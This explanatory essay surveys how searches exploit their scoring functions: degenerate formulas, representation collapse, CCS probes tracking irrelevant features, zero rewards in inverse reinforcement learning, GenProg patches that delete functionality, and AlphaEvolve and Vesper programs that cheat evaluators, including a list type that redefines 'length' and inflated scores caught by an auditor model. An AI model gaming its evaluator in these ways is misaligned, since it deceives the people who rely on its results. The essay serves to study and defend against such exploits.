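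Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, discard any data point at which a denominator is exactly zero. For a constant formula, this rule removes every point. If the code then adds up the errors, the total is zero, which is a perfect score, so the code has to reject such formulas explicitly.

With this test, Schmidt and Lipson found the circle in all 20 trials of their 2010 experiments, each in less than a minute. Their earlier scores failed in all 20 trials of one hour each. In the 2009 work, the program ran for 30 to 40 hours to find the energy law of a real double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. A person made the final choice from a list of about ten formulas. When the program had only the positions of a single pendulum, it returned the equation of a circle. That equation is correct, because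 the pendulum's arm has a fixed length, but it doesn't describe the pendulum's energy.

### A score that every formula satisfies

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, found an error in the published score for systems with more than two variables. In such systems, the supplement tells the reader to allow for the fact that $y$ changes when $x$ does, taking the rate $dy/dx$ from the data. Write $a$ for $\partial f/\partial x$, $b$ for $\partial f/\partial y$ and $m$ for the measured $dy/dx$. The formula's prediction is then

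$$\frac{\delta x}{\delta y}=\frac{b+a/m}{a+bm}=\frac{(a+bm)/m}{a+bm}=\frac{1}{m}.$$

But $1/m$ is the measured $dx/dy$, so the calculation compares the measurement with itself, and every formula gets the perfect score wherever the ratio is defined. The supplement works through this calculation for the energy of the double pendulum and presents the agreement as confirmation, although any other formula would have agreed too. Hillar and Sommer also calculated the published score on Schmidt and Lipson's own data for an oscillating mass and found that it was flat.

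This does not show that the 2009 results were wrong. With a flat score, the evolutionary search could not have selected better equations, yet it found recognisable energy laws. Hillar and Sommer think the program probably used ordinary partial derivatives instead of the published definition.

They also dispute the claim that the program worked without prior knowledge of physics. If the two variables are a position $x$ and its velocity $v$, they argue, the score they think the program used is best when

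$$v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\dot{v}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}=0.$$

For a system with one position, this only requires $f$ to be conserved, which is not a hidden law of mechanics. With several positions, it requires each position and its velocity to balance separately. This condition follows from Hamilton's equations of mechanics in suitable coordinates, but not from conservation alone, so their objection is stronger for more complicated systems. *Science* rejected their comment. They had released an earlier version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, in 2009, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal.

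Even a correctly defined derivative test can accept unwanted formulas. If energy passes, so does any smooth function of it, such as its square, but this does little harm. *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Functions* (Ruijter, 2017) describes a more serious case, a formula that passes perfectly by memorising the data. The formula is a product with one factor for each data point, and each factor equals zero on the line that best fits the data around that point. The product is zero at every data point and has the right slope there. Because the formula grows with the number of data points, a limit on formula length excludes it. A preference for short formulas therefore helps here, although it is a hazard when zero is allowed.

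### Representations that are the same for every input

A representation is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from an input, such as a photograph, for use in other tasks. Researchers can train a network to produce representations without labelling the photographs. They make two altered versions of each one, perhaps a crop and a copy with different colours, and train the network to give both versions similar numbers. If $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the two lists for photograph $i$, a simple loss (a score to be minimised) is

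$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2.$$

A network that gives every photograph the same numbers has a loss of zero. Researchers call this collapse.

Training can reach this trivial solution. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2021) used a closely related loss, but held the network's output for one version fixed as a target while adjusting the network on the other. When they stopped holding the target fixed, the loss quickly fell to its minimum. A classifier using the resulting representation was right 0.1% of the time on a test with 1,000 categories, no better than guessing, compared with about 68% when the target was held fixed.

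Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2022) exclude collapse more directly in *VICReg*. They calculate the standard deviation $s_j$ of each number in the list across a batch of photographs, and add a penalty of

$$\max(0,\,1-s_j).$$

A constant output has a standard deviation of zero and receives the full penalty. A network could avoid this penalty by filling the list with copies of one varying number, so a second penalty discourages correlations between positions in the list.

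Neither penalty requires the representation to contain anything useful. If someone stamped the same random serial number on both versions of each photograph, a network could satisfy the loss by reading the number and ignoring the picture. Sobal and colleagues (2022) found a milder case in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. They trained networks on videos of a moving dot against a noisy background. The networks did well when the noise changed in every frame, but when it stayed fixed throughout each video, they represented the background instead of the dot. The loss rewards features that differ between videos and stay constant within each one, and the fixed background fit that description.

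### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used agreement to search a language model for information about whether statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The language model processes both, and a small classifier called a probe takes the model's activations, the numbers the model calculates during processing, as input. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "yes" statement and $p^-$ for the "no" statement.

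If the probe tracks truth, the two probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ should add up to 1, so the consistency loss is $(p^+-(1-p^-))^2$. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything has zero consistency loss. Burns and colleagues therefore add a confidence loss, $\min(p^+,p^-)^2$, which is zero only if the probe assigns probability 0 to at least one of the two statements.

| Probe | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
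|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 to everything | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Always correct | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" to every question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best constant probability is 0.4, but the confidence term gives it a much higher loss than a correct probe. The last row is also a null candidate, because it ignores the question and looks only at whether the statement ends in "yes" or "no". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for the "no" statements. A linear probe can then no longer rate every "yes" statement above every "no" statement. A probe that tracks truth still gets the same loss as one that gives exactly the opposite answers, so someone has to decide afterwards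 whether a high output means true or false.

Across six language models and ten data sets, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It clearly found something close to the truth in those tests, but the loss alone does not explain why.

*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, not only truth. If a rule $h$ assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for example according to whether it contains an even number of letters, then a probe with $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ has a total loss of zero.

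The proof allows the probe to be any function. Real probes are usually linear, but even a linear probe can reproduce almost any pattern of answers to about 2,000 questions if the activations consist of 4,096 numbers and are not unusually dependent on one another. Testing on held-out questions would expose a probe that had memorised a random pattern, though not one that had found a real but irrelevant feature, because that feature would also be present in the new questions.

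Farquhar and colleagues also trained probes on film reviews to which they had added one of two irrelevant words, "banana" or "shed", at random. The probes often detected the word instead of whether the review was favourable. In another test, the text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe tended to detect her opinion. These results show that standard training can reach the unwanted solutions despite the confidence term. The researchers planted these features and made them prominent, so the tests do not measure how often the method fails on ordinary text.

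### A reward of zero

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behavior. The goal is represented by a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to each state, or situation. Researchers usually assume that the agent acts to maximize its total reward over time, with a reward's value multiplied by a fraction $\gamma$ for each step of delay.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given pattern of behaviour. Suppose the agent always takes action 1. Let $P_1$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1, and $P_a$ the same matrix for another action $a$. The total value of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, $V=R+\gamma P_1V$, which gives $V=(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R$. Action 1 is optimal if no other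 action leads to a better next state on average. So for every other action $a$, and in every state,

$$(P_1-P_a)(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R\ge 0.$$

With $R=0$, this inequality becomes $0\ge 0$. No action is better than another, so all behaviour is optimal. This also holds for any reward that is the same in every state.

Ng and Russell address this by preferring rewards under which the observed action is better than the next best action by a wide margin. They maximise the sum of this margin over all states, with a cap on the size of the rewards. They also subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards, to favour simple reward functions that are zero in most states.

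The penalty can bring the trivial solution back. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and from either one the agent can choose to go to A or to B. It always goes to B. Ng and Russell's condition then reduces to $r_B\ge r_A$. The margin is $r_B-r_A$ in each state, so with rewards capped between $-1$ and 1 the search maximises

$$2(r_B-r_A)-\lambda(|r_A|+|r_B|).$$

Each unit of reward at B, or of negative reward at A, adds 2 to the score and subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the search returns the largest rewards allowed, $r_B=1$ and $r_A=-1$. If $\lambda$ is above 2, it returns zero for both. Ng and Russell observed this sudden switch and suggested setting $\lambda$ just below the value where it occurs, to get the simplest nonzero reward.

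The agent's behaviour shows that it prefers B to A, but the margin is a convention, because the sizes 1 and $-1$ come entirely from the cap. Later methods often avoid a reward of zero by allowing for mistakes by the agent. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) assume that better courses of action are more likely but not certain. A reward of zero then predicts random behaviour, so it fits badly if the agent goes to B every time.

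### Simplicity and irrational agents

People are not perfectly rational, so a researcher who wants to infer their goals also has to infer how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, describe a person by a pair $(p,R)$, where the planner $p$ is a procedure that turns a reward $R$ into behaviour. A pair fits if $p(R)$ equals the behaviour that the researcher observes. They point out that some absurd pairs fit perfectly:

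| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything |
| Always picks the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Always picks the action with the least immediate reward | $-1$ for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

One might hope to exclude these pairs by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, written $K$. Any pair that fits can produce the behaviour $\pi$ by running the planner on the reward, so $K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1$, where $c_1$ is the length of a short piece of code. In the other direction, a program for the behaviour needs only a little extra code to produce any pair in the table, so $K(\text{absurd pair})\le K(\pi)+c_2$. Together these give

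$$K(\text{absurd pair})\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$$

for every pair that fits. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as the simplest explanation available. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably more complex, because it contains information that the behaviour lacks, such as which of the person's actions were mistakes. They conclude that a researcher needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

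The first part of the argument is a proof, but it shows only that the absurd pairs are "about as simple" as the true one, so the true pair could still be somewhat shorter. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability. If the true pair were 20 bits shorter than its rivals, it would be about a million times as likely, and the proof does not rule that out. Kokotajlo (2019) argued along these lines in *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. His reply is a fair objection to the claim that simplicity must fail, but it gives no reason to expect the true pair to be shorter. The absurd pairs need so little extra code that a large gap would be surprising.

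Another possible answer is to watch the person in more situations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an experimenter who can choose the environments can narrow down the reward a great deal, provided the agent acts optimally. This does not help when the planner is unknown, because the first planner in the table can also contain the person's behaviour in all the new situations.

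A more practical answer is to make modest assumptions. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner from data. They needed either some tasks where the reward was known or an assumption that the person was close to optimal. Either requirement rules out the planner that ignores rewards, but the first does so only if the known tasks have different rewards and the person uses the same planner on every task. The need for such assumptions agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion more than it refutes it.

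Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns which explanations would fit a person's behavior. They did not run a search that returned a reward of zero for a real person. Most practical methods fix the planner in advance, so they cannot return the absurd pairs. But if the fixed planner is wrong, the search will treat the person's mistakes as things the person wanted.

### Measuring goal-directedness against a uniform predictor

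MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use prediction to exclude zero in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it picks actions at random. For a simple choice among $k$ actions, one can write the idea as

$$\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\pi_\beta(a)-\log_2\frac{1}{k}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a)\propto e^{\beta U(a)}.$$

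Here $U(a)$ is how well action $a$ serves the goal, and $\beta$ is how reliably the system picks better actions. The expectation is over the actions the system takes. If $U$ is zero or any other constant, every action gets the same probability and the score is zero. A goal scores above zero only if it improves the predictions.

Suppose a system chooses among four actions, one of which achieves the goal. If it picks that action 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the goal scores about 0.64 bits per choice. The maximum is 2 bits, for a system that always picks the right action.

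Armstrong and Mindermann's second pair can still score highly if the user places no limits on the goal. A goal of "doing whatever this system does" predicts a perfectly regular system without error and scores the full 2 bits. MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness with respect to chosen variables, such as the temperature of a room, so the user can leave actions out of the goal. If $\beta$ can be negative, the third pair also reappears, because a goal and its opposite then score the same. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out the opposite goal by assuming that the system is not trying to fail.

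A random predictor is also easy to beat. A broken heater that is always on will appear to have the goal of keeping the house warm, and over a winter in which the house always needs heating, it will score as highly as a working thermostat. A stricter test would compare each device with a predictor based on how often the heater is on but not on the temperature. Neither device would beat that predictor in midwinter, but in spring, when the house needs heating some of the time, only the thermostat would.

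## Programs that pass a few tests without doing the task

Each test in a test suite gives a program an input and checks the output. A program that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, so even a thousand tests leave nearly all of them unchecked. A search that scores programs by the tests they pass can therefore return one that fails on most other inputs. If the check on each output is too weak, the search can also return a program that does nothing useful on any input.

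### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts numbers, and each test checks only whether the output is in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Stricter checks rule out more bad routines, as the table shows for the input 3, 1, 2.

| Routine | Output | In order? | Right length? | Same numbers as the input? |
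|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | (empty) | Yes | No | No |
| Repeats the first number | 3, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Returns the input unchanged | 3, 1, 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sorts | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A test that makes all three checks accepts only the right answer, but the tests may still cover too few inputs. If every test list is already in order, a routine that returns its input unchanged will pass. One randomly shuffled list of five different numbers would expose it 119 times out of 120. A routine could also store the right answers to the tests and return an empty list for any other input. It would pass any fixed set of tests but fail on held-out lists, provided that the check covers more than order, since an empty list counts as sorted.

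Westley Weimer, one of the developers of the program-repair system GenProg, has reported that in a trial at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, GenProg changed a faulty sorting program so that it always returned an empty list. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so an empty list passed. A search can easily find this kind of solution. In a routine with one mistake, any single edit that makes it stop early may be enough, while a real repair needs the right edit in the right place.

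### GenProg's claimed repairs

GenProg starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. It alters the program by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the code, scores each altered version by the number of tests it passes, and makes new versions from the better ones until one passes every test. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs, for about $8 each.

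Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, rechecked GenProg's 414 published patches. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the correct output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the defect. Only 110 patches, covering 18 defects, were plausible, and only 5, covering 2 defects, were correct.

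The other 304 patches failed tests that GenProg had recorded as passed. Many of the tests for libtiff, an image library, were too weak. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program finished without signalling an error, and 137 of the 155 libtiff patches gave wrong output. The script that checked patches to the PHP interpreter was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter. A patch that damaged the interpreter could therefore crash the script, and GenProg could count the crash as a pass.

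The 110 plausible patches did pass their tests, but 104 of them did no more than a single deletion would, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Often only one test used the faulty feature, so a patch could remove the failure by deleting the feature. Some patches left programs unable to do ordinary work, such as decompressing a non-empty file. Others opened a security hole by removing a safety check that had been too strict, and still passed because no test required the check to block anything.

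Most anecdotes about exploits don't include the total number of solutions found, but these figures do. About 95% of GenProg's 110 plausible patches amounted to deletions, and they came from an ordinary search by people who wanted real repairs. The sample is narrow, since many patches address the same defect and all come from one benchmark. Rinard's group at MIT, which did the re-analysis, also builds competing repair systems, but it supplied a failing test for each incorrect patch, so others can check its verdicts.

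### Kali, a search that only deletes

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It makes a condition always true or always false, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement. It tries these edits on the 500 statements that seem most related to the failure and accepts a patch if the program then passes every test. Each defect it could patch had fewer than 1,700 possible patches, and Kali typically took tens of minutes to find one that passed.

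The table compares Kali with GenProg and two related systems. RSRepair uses random search instead of evolution, and AE is designed to avoid testing equivalent patches twice.

| System | Defects attempted | Repairs first reported | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
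| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Kali serves as a baseline, as "never a tornado" did for Finley's forecasts. It shows how much of the score a search can get from deletion alone, and the more elaborate systems scored no higher on these defects. Deletion is occasionally right, just as a constant forecast is. For two of Kali's three correct patches, the developers had also deleted an "if" statement. Even Kali's wrong patches often pointed to the line that the developers later changed, so they could help a programmer who knew not to install them.

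### What more tests achieved

Adding tests can rule out incorrect patches without leading the search to correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty scripts, added a test to expose each plausible but incorrect patch, and reran GenProg on every case where it had produced one. It returned 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. After they added a test for each of those two defects, GenProg returned no patches.

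The new tests therefore corrected the score but did not lead to a single repair. One reason is that GenProg could rarely generate a correct patch. SPR, a later system from the same group, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have generated only 3 of those patches.

The score also gave the search little guidance. For most defects, only one test failed at the start, so the unpatched program was one point short of the maximum and no partial repair could score in between. In such cases, evolution is hardly better than independent random guessing. RSRepair's developers reported that random search found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

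Adding information that the tests lacked gave better results. Prophet, another system from the MIT group, learned from a large collection of human patches which kinds of edit tend to succeed, and used this to rank which patches to try first. It found correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects, compared with GenProg's 2. Prophet also had a richer set of edits to choose from, so the improvement wasn't due to the learning alone.

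Durieux and colleagues found the same problem on another benchmark. They ran GenProg, Kali and a third system on 224 defects in Java programs, and judged only 8 of the 42 plausible patches they examined to be undoubtedly correct.

### What collections of anecdotes can show

Many researchers have seen a search exploit its score, but few have published the details. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* contains 32 stories chosen from 90 submissions to a call on mailing lists. Its organisers invited the people involved in each story to become co-authors, so the accounts are mostly first-hand. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 stories from other kinds of machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers themselves. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game that made it look successful.

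One well-documented story is enough to prove that an ordinary search can reach an exploit. The newer collection is especially useful for this because it mostly leaves out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a system will misbehave. Dharna and colleagues looked instead for behaviour that surprised people who were working on something else. The stories can also show how an exploit works, which helps others look for the same weakness in their own scores.

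The stories cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many uneventful searches took place for each one. *The Surprising Creativity* claims that its stories show "how common and widespread such surprising results are in practice". Their variety supports "widespread", but "common" would require a count of all the searches. The number of stories is also not a count of exploits, because both collections include successes. The 2026 collection, for example, begins with AlphaGo's "Move 37" in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

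Dharna and colleagues also argue that modern models trained on internet-scale data can make the old failures worse. That is plausible, since a model that writes better code can presumably find more ways to satisfy a bad check. But a comparison of two hand-picked collections can't establish the claim. Testing it requires an experiment that gives different models the same task and scoring function.

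### Exploits in searches guided by language models

GenProg could only delete or copy existing code, whereas AlphaEvolve uses a language model that can write any code, so there are more good candidates to find and also more exploits. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. They call exploitation of the score "a frequent failure pattern" but do not count the cases.

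AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but a candidate program can still distort its score through the objects it returns. One mathematician reported a program that returned a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length", so the evaluator no longer measured what the mathematician had intended. Another said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating".

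Changes meant to help the search can create new gaps in the score. One participant, a mathematician, wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible (strictly hyperplanes, the equivalent in higher dimensions). The score counted only planes, so it showed no progress between six and five, much like GenProg's one failing test. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested partial credit for five planes that cut nearly all the edges. The mathematician replied that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. Partial credit would reward progress, but it may lead the search towards arrangements that can't be completed. They discussed a large penalty for each missed edge, which would keep complete solutions on top while still allowing the search to pass through incomplete ones.

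### Checks at finitely many points

Georgiev and colleagues had to check some conditions at a finite number of points, including one about polynomials whose coefficients are all $1$ or $-1$. For such a polynomial $p$ of degree $n$, they wanted the smallest value of

$$\frac{|p(z)|}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

on the circle $|z|=1$ to be as large as possible. A computer cannot try every point on the circle, so the evaluator used $K$ evenly spaced ones.

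For example, the polynomial $1+z$ is zero at $z=-1$, so its true score is 0. With three evenly spaced points starting at $z=1$, none of which is $-1$, the evaluator returns about 0.71. With five points it returns 0.44, and with 101 points 0.02. The error can only raise the score, because the smallest of a few values is never below the true minimum. A search for high scores will therefore tend to favour polynomials that dip between the points.

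Georgiev and colleagues used a fairly coarse set of points during the search to save time, then recalculated the results with more points afterwards. This is a good check on the final answer, though it cannot recover the effort that a search spends on false leads. It is also possible to calculate how many points are enough. The slope of $p$ on the circle is at most $1+2+\dots+n=n(n+1)/2$, and no point on the circle is further than $\pi/K$ from one that the evaluator checks. The reported score can therefore exceed the true one by at most

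$$\frac{\pi\, n\sqrt{n+1}}{2K}.$$

For degree 100, about 16,000 points guarantee an error below 0.1. This bound is cautious, and fewer points will often do.

Testing only some points is enough when a single point can prove the claim. In another problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for a counterexample to Schmeisser's conjecture, which says that every point in a certain region lies within distance 1 of some critical point of a polynomial. They tested selected points in the region. A point more than distance 1 from every critical point would have disproved the conjecture, regardless of the points they skipped.

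### Exact verification

A formal proof shows that a result holds in all cases, not just the tested ones. Georgiev and colleagues obtained such a proof for one result about Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. They worked in a finite space where a prime number $p$ determines the number of points, and they aimed to make the set as small as possible for every suitable prime.

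AlphaEvolve first wrote a program that constructed such sets, and the evaluator scored the program by the average rescaled size of its sets over many large primes. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google DeepMind, then derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers compared the formula with the sizes they had measured. Another system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

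This worked in three dimensions. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the measured sizes. The mathematicians therefore checked the argument by hand. Even a complete formal proof guarantees only the statement someone wrote down. For example, one could prove in Lean that a routine's output is in order even if the routine always returns an empty list.

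It takes less effort to make invalid candidates impossible. In a problem about polynomials whose roots must lie inside a disc, the evaluator moved any root outside the disc to the edge before calculating the score, so a program could not raise its score by breaking the rule. This works only for rules that code can enforce in this way, and it would not have helped with the polynomial that dips between the checked points.

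### Criticising the score before the run

A full AlphaEvolve experiment can take days and thousands of calls to a language model, so finding a bad score early saves time and computation. Bäuerle and colleagues describe an interface that adds two checks before the search begins. The user first runs the starting program and the evaluation function in an isolated sandbox and looks at the scores and a picture of the result. A critique agent, which is a language model given a list of exploits that the AlphaEvolve team has seen before, then reviews the set-up and reports possible weaknesses. The user can change the score and repeat both checks before starting the full search.

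The mathematicians found the critique helpful, and Bäuerle and colleagues say it was effective at catching common exploits, but they give no figures and describe the empirical evidence for their tools as limited. Exploits still commonly appeared during the search, as one would expect, because the starting program is usually a simple, genuine attempt at the task and the agent's list contains only known tricks. Many participants handled the rest by running a short experiment, looking at what the search exploited, and starting again with a better scoring function. This was easier for them than it would be for most researchers because they had no strict limits on computing time.

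### How one inflated score spreads

An exploit that the evaluator doesn't catch can also affect the rest of the search, because high-scoring programs become parents of new ones. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested a defence against this in Vesper, a system much like AlphaEvolve except that its language model can run and debug a program before submitting it. The task was to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, to maximise the sum of their radii.

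Vesper keeps five populations, called islands, each with at most five programs. It picks a parent from the top 20% of an island with probability 0.7 and from the rest with probability 0.3. On an island with five programs, the top 20% is a single program, so a program that ranks first because of an inflated score becomes the parent of about 70% of the island's new programs.

If a flawed program's offspring keep the flaw and also get inflated scores, four of them are enough to displace every program without the flaw on the island. This should take about six new programs or fewer. After every 50 programs, Vesper copies the best ones from each island to its neighbours. The five islands form a ring, so the flaw could reach all of them after two rounds of copying. With the stronger model, the runs without a defence produced between 450 and 750 programs, which left plenty of time for the flaw to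 spread.

To guard against programs that exploit the evaluator, Vesper audits each new program between scoring and parent selection. A separate language model reads the program and assesses whether it is a real attempt to solve the problem. If the model flags the program as an exploit, Vesper leaves it out of the parent pool, however high its score.

Ishibashi and colleagues ran each version of the system twice, with and without the audit. They also varied whether the model could consult a database of past attempts. The table gives the best valid result from each pair of runs. For the runs without an audit, the researchers discarded all scores above 3 afterwards.

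| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs flagged by the audit | Best with audit | Best without audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without the audit, the highest raw score from the stronger model was above 10 billion. The audit kept such scores out of the results. The best valid result was the same or better without the audit in every case, so the figures reported by Ishibashi and colleagues don't support their claim that it improved the search with the stronger model. Audits use up part of a fixed budget, so the audited runs with the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. The unaudited runs may also have found their best valid programs before any exploit took over,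 or on islands that it had not reached. With one task and two runs for each version, the experiment can't show whether an audit would matter more in a longer search.

The difference between the two models is more convincing. If the cheaper model had produced exploits at a rate of 7.8%, the chance of seeing none in 101 independent programs would be about 1 in 3,600. The real chance is higher because programs in the same search are not independent. The cheaper model was also the auditor, and it might overlook its own exploits. But the unaudited runs also support the difference, since the cheaper model never produced an impossible score there and the stronger one did. Unlike the anecdotes, this is a like-for-like comparison, although it covers only two models.

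A simple geometric bound would have ruled out the largest scores without an auditor. The circles' total area cannot exceed the area of the square, so their radii cannot add up to more than $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, or about 2.88. Smaller errors are harder to notice. If the evaluator ignored overlaps of up to 0.000015 to allow for rounding, a program could enlarge every circle slightly and add about 0.0002 to its score. That is roughly the margin between Vesper's best result and AlphaEvolve's 2.6358, so a comparison this close needs a much stricter check.

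## Scores measured against a null baseline

Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle all wanted a score that gave Finley no credit for agreement by chance. The usual method is to score a candidate and a null candidate on the same data, then rescale so that the null candidate gets 0 and perfect performance gets 1. Rescaling makes the score easier to read, but doesn't by itself stop a search from returning the null candidate.

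### Why rescaling keeps the same winner

Meteorologists call the rescaled number a skill score. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference website by meteorologists, gives the general form, which in symbols is

$$N(c)=\frac{S(c)-B}{P-B}.$$

Here $S(c)$ is the ordinary score of candidate $c$, $B$ is the baseline and $P$ is a perfect score. For two candidates on the same data, the baseline cancels out of the difference:

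$$N(c_1)-N(c_2)=\frac{S(c_1)-S(c_2)}{P-B}.$$

If perfect performance scores higher than the baseline, the denominator is positive, so candidates rank the same by rescaled score $N$ as by ordinary score $S$. A search that maximises $N$ therefore returns the same candidate as one that maximises $S$.

In Finley's case the "never" rule gets 2,752 forecasts right out of 2,803, and Finley got 2,708. His normalised accuracy is

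$$\frac{2708-2752}{2803-2752}=-\frac{44}{51}=-0.86,$$

while "never" gets 0. The version of his forecasts with about half the tornado warnings withdrawn at random gets −0.45. The order is the same as before, with "never" on top.

Errors work the same way. If $S$ is the negative of the mean squared error and the baseline is a constant forecast of the mean, the formula becomes

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{MSE of the forecast}}{\text{MSE of the mean}}.$$

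In the ten-day sales series, the informed forecast has an $R^2$ of 0.23 and a forecast of zero every day has an $R^2$ of −0.23. These scores are more informative than the raw errors of 2.12 and 3.40, but they rank the forecasts in the same order. On a single series, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) also ranks forecasts in the same order as the MAE, which here puts the forecast of zero first.

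Rescaling does supply a natural cut-off at zero. A user can tell from a score of −0.86, but not from an accuracy of 96.6%, that Finley's forecasts did worse than a constant answer. If the search rejects every candidate that scores zero or less, it returns nothing when the candidates are Finley's forecasts, the thinned-out version and "never". That is better than reporting "never" as a success with 98.2% accuracy, although the user still has no forecasting rule.

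### Adding up scores from different tasks

Rescaling can change which candidate wins when a search averages scores over several data sets, because each score has its own denominator. For example, a null candidate might get 98% accuracy on task A and 50% on task B.

| Candidate | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average accuracy | Normalised, A | Normalised, B | Average normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
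| X | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Y | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.840 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Y has the higher average accuracy, but X has the higher average normalised score. After normalisation, one percentage point of accuracy on task A counts 25 times as much as one on task B. This weighting is defensible because X removed half of the null candidate's errors on A, but on a small data set that half may be one or two cases that X got right by luck.

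Pooling cases from different places before calculating the score can also make a forecast with no skill look skilled. Suppose it rains on 90% of days in one town and 10% of days in another, and a forecaster always predicts rain in the first and never in the second. In each town this is a constant forecast with no skill. In the combined data, the forecaster predicts rain on 90% of the wet days and 10% of the dry ones, and a score that subtracts the second rate from the first gives 0.8. Hamill and Juras (2006) examine how three common scores can misjudge skill in this way. A score meant to reward only the ability to tell one day from another needs a separate baseline for each town.

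### Heidke, Peirce and Gilbert on Finley's table

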